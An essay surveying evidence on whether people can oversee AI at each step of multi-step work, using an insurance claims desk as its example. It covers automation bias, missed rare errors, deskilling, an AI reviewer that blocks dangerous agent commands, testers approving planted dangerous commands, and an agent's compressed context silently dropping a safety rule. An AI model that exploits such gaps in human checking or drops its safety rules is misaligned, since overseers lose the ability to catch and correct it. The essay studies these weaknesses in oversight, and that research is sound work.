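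In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones and asked people for help with the parts it was least sure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on a set of factual searches, but did not raise it on the three deception tasks. The researchers suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. The same could happen on a claims desk, where people might review five small outputs well without anyone asking whether the claim as a whole makes sense.

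### A larger test on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues followed this work in October 2026 with a study of 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks resemble overseeing an AI, such as checking facts, judging whether a plan is unsafe and recognising when a model is lying. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each item.

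People scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. An oracle that picked the right answer whenever either had it would therefore have scored 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above Sonnet alone. If the errors had been independent, this potential gain would have been about 21.7 points. Overlapping errors reduced it by roughly nine points, but the remaining potential gain was still large.

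Adding a second model would have helped less than adding people. The error correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On the held-out test items, an oracle choosing between people and one of the models would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for an oracle choosing between the two models. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern with image networks.

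Two features of the study probably make the opportunity look larger than it would be in ordinary work. First, the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect model leaves little to correct. They left out a test of finding hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8%, which would have limited the opportunity to 4.2%. Second, the three-person vote makes the human answer more accurate than most individuals' answers, and few insurers would have three handlers check one invoice date. However, the participants were online workers, and specialists might have corrected more errors.

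The results with AI assistance were worse. Under one method, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short reason. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet therefore dropped from 12.7% to about 7%. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but one of the others was right, people rarely chose the right one. On a set of questions about lying models, they chose it 11% of the time.

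Another method, in which Gemini split up the task and filled in the parts it was confident about, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work. With both methods, people became worse at recognising unsafe plans and better at approving safe ones.

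These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people to them at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models in the main comparison could search on two of the datasets. This difference may explain part of a 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those datasets. Still, the same pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help, and it resembles what Xu and colleagues found. An insurer that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this pattern.

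The researchers then tried to capture some of this potential gain by routing, or choosing between the human and AI answers for each item. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, although it helped in some combinations.

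The main difficulty was telling right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For people, the same comparison using agreement within the group of three gave 64%. The researchers also gave a language model written rules about the kinds of question that people had answered better in the study by Xu and colleagues. Its choices were about a percentage point less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. The rules therefore didn't carry over from one collection of tasks to another, and an insurer would probably have to learn from its own claims where its handlers are better than the AI.

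### Studies with experts

Professionals might do better than online workers at the task and at knowing when to disagree with the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, including those of dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists looking for lesions in the colon. Other datasets covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Across all ten, the person was right and the AI wrong in 13% of cases, and the reverse was true in 21%.

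When people received the AI's answer as advice, they mostly kept their own answers. They accepted only 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them, though they also rejected 80% of the incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which one person and the AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. That procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average and 0.2 points at the least. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

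On average, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Compared with the AI alone, the procedure therefore lost about 6 points by overruling correct AI answers (29% of 21) and gained about 6 by overruling incorrect ones (47% of 13). By this rough estimate, two people and an AI did about as well as the AI alone, while people with AI advice did 3 or 4 points worse. In some datasets, though, people with advice already beat the AI, and the procedure increased their lead.

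Both arrangements worked better the more accurate the people were on their own, but for the most accurate third, the advantage of separate judgements over advice shrank to 1.9 points. In the larger dermatology dataset, adding explanations to the AI's advice made no improvement, while separate judgements raised accuracy by 3 points.

*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that an AI agent helped physicians most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where their unaided accuracy was lowest. Gains like this come from cases that the AI gets right and the physician would have got wrong. They are a good reason to give physicians the AI, but they don't show that physicians using the AI do better than the AI alone.

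A study of prenatal scans comes closer to the harder test. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a specialised system that looks for a missing corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The AI alone scored 97% and senior clinicians alone scored 96.8%. Averaging the AI's probability with a senior clinician's confidence gave 98.1%. The lead over the AI alone is uncertain, because the comparison used only 100 cases and the AI's score is an average across datasets while the combined score comes from one. Still, Steyvers and colleagues would expect a specialised tool and an expert of almost equal skill to do better together.

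The clinicians in that study gave their own diagnosis and confidence, and a formula combined the judgements. Zöller and colleagues also combined separate judgements. With oversight at each step, by contrast, the handler usually sees the tool's answer first and then decides whether to accept it. An insurer could ask handlers to extract every date themselves before seeing the tool's version, but it would then be paying them to do the work it bought the tool to do.

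## Whether people catch AI errors when they check

Checking an answer that is already on the screen is a different task from judging an item alone. For example, a claims handler may need the date of a loss from an invoice that says "03/08". If the tool has already answered "8 March", the handler checks whether the invoice agrees, and it does if the handler reads the date as the tool did. Starting from the documents, the same handler might have noticed that the customer filed the claim in August, which suggests the loss was on 3 August.

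Opportunity measures what people get right alone, so it shows only what checking could achieve. The third premise depends on the catch rate, the share of an AI's errors that a person corrects after seeing its answer. People may catch fewer errors than they could because they trust the tool too readily, stop paying close attention, lack the time or knowledge to test its answer, or have lost the skill through disuse. The gap between opportunity and the catch rate can be large, as it was when Shi and colleagues showed people Sonnet's suggestions.

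### Wrong advice and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice in cases whose diagnosis they already know.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced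 group still misrated more than half of the images that had wrong suggestions. A real tool would usually be wrong less often, so the exact figures may not carry over to a clinic.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial, run between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT that they could consult or ignore. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

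That average includes the three cases with sound advice. If the errors didn't affect scores on those, they lowered scores on the three flawed cases by about 28 points, even though consulting ChatGPT was voluntary and only about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every physician had AI advice available and received the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done better without the advice or how much the training helped.

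### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias concerns trust in a particular answer. People whose job is to check face a second problem, even when no machine has suggested an answer.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and asked whether each contained a hand tool. When half of the displays contained one, people missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, people missed 30%. Psychologists call this tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer the low-prevalence effect.

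The effect seems to build up in steps. Searchers who find nothing in one display after another learn that a long search rarely turns up a target, so they give up sooner. In the 2005 experiment, people answered "no target" much faster when targets were rare. Searchers also become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target, because it usually isn't one. When a target finally appears, they may move on before they have looked at it, or look at it and dismiss it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss the further possibility that the features of a rare target draw less of the searcher's attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mostly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

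Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the images they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in a single session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

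The two conditions differed in more than rarity, because the radiologists in the later session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it can't easily explain why they found more. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in that session (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

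### What happens when the tool improves

A more accurate AI makes its own errors rarer, so the low-prevalence effect works against part of the gain. If a tool is wrong on a share *e* of claims and handlers miss a share *m* of its errors, then the share of claims with an uncaught error is

e × m

When the tool's error rate, *e*, falls, the share of errors that people miss, *m*, tends to rise. Suppose a new version of the tool cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and the handlers' miss rate rises from 12% to 30%, as it did for the radiologists. In 100,000 claims, the tool's errors fall tenfold, from 10,000 to 1,000, but uncaught errors fall only fourfold, from 1,200 to 300.

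People could miss a much larger share of errors when those errors are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Source of the miss rates | Tool's error rate | Errors in 100,000 claims | Share missed | Uncaught errors |
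|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 10% | 10,000 | 12% | 1,200 |
| Mammograms | 1% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Screening game | 1.4% | 1,400 | 8% | 112 |
| Screening game | 0.14% | 140 | 73% | 102 |

With the game's miss rates, a tenfold improvement in the tool hardly changes the number of errors that get through. This is probably close to a worst case, because the game's rarest targets were unusual items among many more common ones. They resemble an odd type of error more than the occasional error of an excellent tool. The first pair of rows may also understate the benefit of a better tool, because the 12% comes from a session in which half of the images showed cancer. Handlers would presumably miss more than 12% of errors when only one claim in ten contains one, so the reduction in errors that get through would be closer to tenfold.

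Neither study involved checking an AI, and comparing a date with an invoice isn't much like searching a cluttered picture. Still, in both examples a better tool leaves fewer uncaught errors, but people catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. An insurer that assumed a constant catch rate would expect 120 uncaught errors in the second row and get 300.

### What users of coding agents approve

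Programmers who use AI agents now do this kind of checking all day, and their tools record every decision. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This proves little by itself because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most commands are probably safe. But many users seem to prefer not to check at all. About 62% have either turned off all permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests turned off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

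Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

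Auto mode's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers rejected six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review after the automatic check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. The testers rejected 5% of the commands that the AI missed, compared with 15% of the rest, which means their errors tended to overlap with the AI's. The first premise depends on avoiding this overlap.

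These figures come from a company that was arguing for fewer human approvals, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A claims handler who will have to explain a wrong refusal to a customer may well take more care. An automatic filter should also recognise a clearly dangerous command, whereas a person might be better suited to catching a subtle error. But the commands were meant to be easy to spot, so a catch rate of 13.6% is very low.

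### Bainbridge on monitoring and lost skill

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was the first to state clearly that automation can take away the skills its supervisors need. Writing about factories and aircraft, she argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and that automation makes both of these jobs harder.

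Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator may also lack the knowledge that monitoring demands. Bainbridge asked how a human can judge which of a computer's decisions to accept if the company installed it because human judgement wasn't good enough to make them. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

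A claims handler can check a date against an invoice. But if a payout tool prices a ruined kitchen from thousands of past repairs, the handler can judge only whether the sum looks reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, which would make human checks weakest on the steps where errors are hardest to recognise.

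Taking over is hard because skills fade. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried most about the next generation. The operators of her day had learned to do the work by hand before it was automated, but their successors would not have that experience. Similarly, a new handler who has only checked extracted dates may never learn which invoices tend to be misleading.

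Part of her argument favours checking at every step over checking only at the end. Operators keep an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Some came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A handler who has followed a claim from the first document already has such a picture, while one who receives only the finished letter has to build it from scratch.

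The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare procedures done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

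This result is worrying, but lost skill may not explain it. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the tool, and the number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. Three months also seems a short time for people with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. They may have got used to a screen that marks polyps for them, and looked less hard when it didn't. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. There is also some evidence in the other direction. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study as a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from working with the tool.

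### Green's case against oversight rules

Laws and company policies often respond to worries about an automated tool by requiring a person to oversee it. The policy scholar Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they require people to notice and overrule an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do.

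The rule then does harm by letting agencies adopt tools they could not defend on the tools' own record, because a person has the final say. The public feels safer than it should. When a tool fails, the reviewer takes the blame, while the vendor and the managers who bought the tool escape it. Suppose an insurer's tool wrongly refuses one claim in 20, and a regulator accepts this because a handler reviews every refusal. If handlers catch errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they will still sign off on about 86% of the wrong refusals.

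Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review both.

Green's argument seems right as a criticism of rules that assume oversight works. It is less clear that people can't oversee AI under any conditions, because organisations often set up the work badly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid the evidence the reviewer needed. She also distinguishes an advisory review, where the system can go ahead even if the reviewer records a rejection, from a gate, where what happens next depends on the reviewer's decision. How far Green's argument applies therefore depends on how much redesigning the task improves people's checking.

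### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images, then saw an AI's decision and could change their minds. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. These losses are far smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, where readers saw the suggestion from the start. The tasks and participants also differed, so answering first may explain only part of the difference.

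In a similar study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answers of an AI assistant called CORA, with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%).

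The study's counts imply that CORA was wrong in about 92 of the 736 decisions. In those cases, physicians were right about 52% of the time before they saw CORA's answer and about 34% afterwards. Making their own judgement first did not stop physicians from giving up correct answers, though they still caught about a third of CORA's errors.

Neither study randomly assigned people to judge before or after seeing the AI's opinion. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, did compare the AI giving a first opinion with the AI giving a second. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. But this result concerns overall accuracy, which can rise even while people catch fewer of the AI's errors, so whether judging first helps people catch those errors still hasn't been tested directly.

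### Evidence and warnings beside each answer

Showing the source of each answer should let a person check it quickly. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the sources were informative. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and on 65.8% otherwise. Physicians used the sources to decide whether to keep their own answers. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

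The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random. Wrong answers with apparently good support may also be more tempting for other reasons. But the pattern makes sense. In the burst-pipe claim, an insurer could display "03/08" from the invoice beside the extracted date, 8 March, and the evidence would appear to confirm the error.

AI-generated explanations have a weaker record of helping people catch errors than sources do. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

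Warnings worked better in a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

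The trial tested the two cues together, so we don't know which one helped. The traffic light was based on the average of ratings from three other language models. Models tend to share errors, so the light may be green for mistakes that only a person would notice.

### Planted errors

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an organisation can plant some to make them more common. Airports already do this with software that adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then displays a message that it was a test.

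Becker and colleagues tested the effect of planted targets on 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. One display in ten contained a T. In one version, they scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones and circled the target after each answer. People then found more of the T's in the ordinary displays, without raising many more false alarms. Planting the extra targets in a single burst worked about as well. In earlier experiments, remedies such as forcing people to wait before answering or showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at had failed.

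When students searched for both a T and an O, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that people's eyes went more readily to shapes like the planted target, and that they did not search more thoroughly. An insurer that planted misread dates might therefore get handlers who notice more misread dates but are no better at noticing an item that the tool invented.

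Results from other settings are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets increased false alarms in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve cancer detection beyond what two independent readers achieved. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling handlers afterwards which errors were planted might avoid that loss of trust.

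Planted errors can also be used to measure the catch rate, whether or not they improve anyone's attention. If an insurer plants 100 errors over a few months and handlers catch 70, the catch rate for that kind of error is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. Green calls for this sort of evidence before a tool goes into use.

### Limits on the number of checks

The evidence on attention suggests limiting how much a person reviews in one sitting, but this has the weakest support of these remedies. None of these experiments compared results with and without a cap. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic's test, where the rate fell from about 17% to 5% over long sessions. A cap would at best have kept the testers near 17%, which is still poor.

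Checking every step increases the number of reviews, which is a problem for the proposal. A handler who deals with 40 claims a day does 40 reviews if each claim is checked once at the end, but 200 if each claim has five steps and every step is checked. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan gives a person more to disagree with, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of attention. They still suggest that people engage more when a review requires a real decision than when it requires only routine approval.

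## What it costs to check every step

The fourth premise holds that checking every step is worth its cost. The usual argument for it is that errors compound. Suppose an AI gets each of *n* steps right with probability *q*, and success at one step has nothing to do with success at another. The chance that it gets all of them right is

qⁿ

A tool that is right 90% of the time at each of the five steps in a claim gets the whole claim right only 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets 95% of claims right.

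The formula also means that small gains in accuracy allow much longer runs. The chance of a flawless run falls below half at the seventh step if accuracy is 90% per step, at the 69th if it is 99%, and at the 693rd if it is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

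### When errors don't simply multiply

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a textbook model that does not hold in practice. Real runs can go worse or better than the formula predicts.

Long tasks go worse when one error makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested only execution, by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Accuracy per step still fell as the steps accumulated, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, though letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. If an insurer's agent behaves like this, a check that removes an early error also makes errors in later steps less likely.

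Long-running agents also compress their records to save space. *The Horizon Gap* describes how this can silently delete a safety rule given at the start of the task, because the rule hasn't come up since.

Repeating the work doesn't always help. *LEAD* (2026) studied long puzzles made of simple steps and found that a single step that a model consistently gets wrong is enough to make the whole task fail, even with a majority vote among several attempts.

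Runs go better than the formula predicts when errors cluster in a few difficult cases. Suppose four claims in five are easy and the tool never fails on them, and on the rest it gets each step right half the time. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, but it gets about 81% of claims entirely right, compared with 59% if errors were independent. An insurer that multiplied its average success rates would greatly overestimate how many claims contain an error.

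Later steps can also repair earlier errors. An agent that finds no cover on 8 March might notice that the customer filed the claim in August and go back to the invoice. If later steps repaired half of all errors, the 90% tool would get 77% of claims right. Other errors do no harm, such as misreading the price of an item that the policy excludes. But later steps can repair an error only if it causes a visible contradiction, and the burst-pipe refusal was internally consistent.

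### One check for several steps

Compounding shows how often unchecked work goes wrong, but not whether frequent checks are the cheapest remedy. Demirer and colleagues compare the costs directly, in a theory whose latest version dates from October 2026. A firm can have each step done in one of three ways:

- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: the AI does the step and a person checks the result.
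- Automated: the AI does the step and passes the result straight to its next step, with no check.

An automated step occurs only inside an AI chain, which ends in an augmented step. The worker checks only the output of that last step.

If a check takes time *t* and the AI succeeds with probability *q*, the worker needs 1/q attempts on average before one passes. The expected cost of an augmented step is therefore

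t / q

where *t* includes the time spent instructing the AI. For a chain, one attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the expected cost is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where *t* is the time for the final check alone. Adding a step to the chain makes failure more likely but doesn't lengthen the check. Handing that step to a person would break the chain and create another point at which someone has to work or check.

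Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one AI attempt and check | AI success rate | Expected time with AI, checked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Taken one at a time, the first two steps are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, which gives a total of 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three steps and the worker checks each one, as the proposal recommends, the total is 42.4. If the AI does all three and the worker checks only the last, the total is

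4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6

The cheapest arrangement therefore gives the AI the second step, even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time and a person does it for about half the cost. Automating that step isn't worthwhile by itself, since chaining only the second and third steps would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing the second by hand and checking the third. But the second step comes between the first, which is expensive for a person and easy for the AI, and the final check. Having a person do the second step would mean paying 25 for the first step again.

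The arithmetic is right, but the example makes the strong assumption that a check of 4 units at the end can show whether the first step went well, even though checking that step directly takes 25. Nearly all of the saving comes from this assumption. Adding a second check after the middle step would raise the total only from 15.6 to 16.7, because the worker would still avoid checking the first step. If the final check took more than about 9 units, the chain would do worse than the arrangement that totals 35.4 units.

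Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a check could take longer as the chain grows. They argue that longer chains still save money if the extra checking time for each added step costs less than that step would on its own. That is true, but premise 4 depends on whether real checks meet this condition.

The order of the steps also affects the cost. In another example, two steps that AI does fairly well alternate with two that it does badly, and the firm's lowest cost is 28, which it achieves by using no AI. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, one check covers both and the cost falls to 24.2.

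Better AI can also make checks disappear suddenly. In a two-step version of the example, the firm uses no AI while the AI's quality is below 0.5 on a scale that runs to 1. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it has the AI do the easier step and checks the result. Above that, it has the AI do both steps and checks once. An insurer could keep the same checks through several new models and then find that the next one makes half of them no longer worth the cost.

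### Evidence from jobs and business processes

If the theory is right, steps done by AI should occur next to each other. Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in two sources. O*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. The Process Classification Framework is a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, in which practitioners listed the activities in the order they do them. The researchers identified the steps AI performs using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do.

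Runs of AI-performed steps averaged 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but most runs were a single step. After allowing for the type of work, the researchers found that an O*NET task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI when the task just before or after it did. In the 525 groups of business processes, AI was used less where the AI-friendly steps were scattered through the workflow, but the researchers found no clear effect in the 872 occupations.

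The researchers describe these results as associations, and the data have other weaknesses. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so a language model supplied the sequence. The business processes have a documented order, but the researchers had to take the information about AI use from the most similar O*NET tasks. More importantly for premise 4, neither collection shows what people checked. Someone who gives Claude two consecutive steps may review the first result before asking for the second, which would be oversight at each step. The evidence supports the claim that neighbouring steps go to AI together, but not the claim that firms save money by dropping the checks between them.

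### The break-even point on a claims desk

The formulas give an answer for the five-step claim if every step has the same success rate *q* and each step check takes one unit of time, say a minute. Checking every step costs 5/q. If an end check takes *v* minutes, a chain of all five steps costs v/q⁵. The end check is cheaper when

v < 5q⁴

| Success rate per step | Cost of checking every step | Drafts needed with an end check | Longest end check that still saves time |
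|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 | 1.0 minute |
| 80% | 6.3 minutes | 3.1 | 2.0 minutes |
| 90% | 5.6 minutes | 1.7 | 3.3 minutes |
| 95% | 5.3 minutes | 1.3 | 4.1 minutes |
| 99% | 5.1 minutes | 1.05 | 4.8 minutes |

If checking the whole claim takes no longer than checking one step, the two arrangements take the handler equally long when the tool gets about 67% of steps right. With a less accurate tool, the handler would reject so many complete drafts that checking each of the five steps would be quicker.

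As accuracy rises, the limit in the last column approaches five minutes, the total time for the five separate checks. So with a very accurate tool, which arrangement takes less time depends almost entirely on whether a handler can check a whole claim faster than its parts separately.

A handler who checks only the finished letter opens the file once, and may still notice a wrong policy number or an absurd sum. In other kinds of work, a finished product is easier to test than its parts. A programmer can run a complete program to see whether it does what it should, which may be quicker than reading every function.

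In the burst-pipe claim, however, a thorough end check would include most of the five smaller ones. To find out whether the refusal is right, the handler has to trace the date back to the invoice, which is the check on step 2. To approve a payout, they have to compare the prices with the receipts, which is part of the check on step 4. They also need time to build up a picture of the claim from scratch. The end check would therefore take five minutes or more, and checking every step would take less time at any level of accuracy. A two-minute end check would save time mainly by skipping some of these checks.

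The formulas assume that a handler who rejects a draft has the AI start again from the beginning, which favours checking every step. In practice, the handler could correct the date and let the tool redo only what follows. If corrections take the same time under both arrangements, they don't affect the comparison, and the end check saves time whenever it takes less than five minutes. This matters most for inaccurate tools. At a success rate of 80%, the time limit for a worthwhile end check would rise from two minutes to five.

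### Missed errors, harm and irreversible steps

Demirer and colleagues assume that the worker repeats the work until it is right, so every check is correct and no errors remain. The previous section showed that people's actual checking falls far short of this. The model also leaves out the harm an error causes and treats every step as repeatable. But an insurer can't redo a payment that has reached the wrong account, or a refusal that has already led a customer to borrow money for repairs.

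An irreversible step is a good reason to have a person check the work just before it, but a weaker reason to check every earlier step. All five steps of the claim produce only drafts, so a check at the end, before someone sends the letter, comes in time. If an agent ordered repairs during step 4, a person would need to check before it placed the order.

To account for harm, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes dividing the time that an arrangement saves by the extra errors it lets through. Suppose that an end check saves three minutes per claim compared with five step checks but lets through two more wrong decisions in every 100 claims. The break-even point is 3 / 0.02 = 150 minutes per extra wrong decision. The insurer should prefer the end check only if each wrong decision leads to less than 150 minutes of extra work, or the equivalent in money. Dealing with a complaint from a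 customer with a flooded kitchen could easily exceed that.

Lijo also works out when a check is worth doing at all. Let *f* be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, *r* the time it takes to fix it, and *c* the time it costs later if nobody finds it. Checking pays only when the AI's error rate is above

f / (c − r)

If checking a step takes 5 minutes, fixing an error then takes 10, and fixing it later takes 600, checking saves time only when the tool is wrong on more than about 0.85% of steps.

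Above the threshold, a reviewer who knows the tool's error rate and wants to minimise total cost will check for longer when the rate is higher. In this model, the extra checking exactly offsets the extra errors, so 0.85% of the work goes out with an error whether the tool is wrong 2% or 20% of the time. A more accurate tool saves time but doesn't reduce that share until it is accurate enough for the reviewer to stop checking. Making errors easier to find reduces the share because it lowers the threshold. This supports small steps if they make errors easier to find, as they do when the handler sees an invoice next to a date.

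The exact result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent checking, and real reviewers rarely know the error rate. In the same example, Lijo shows that a reviewer who believes the tool is ten times more accurate than it is may finish about 12 minutes sooner, which an insurer that measured only handling time would reward, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors have to be corrected.

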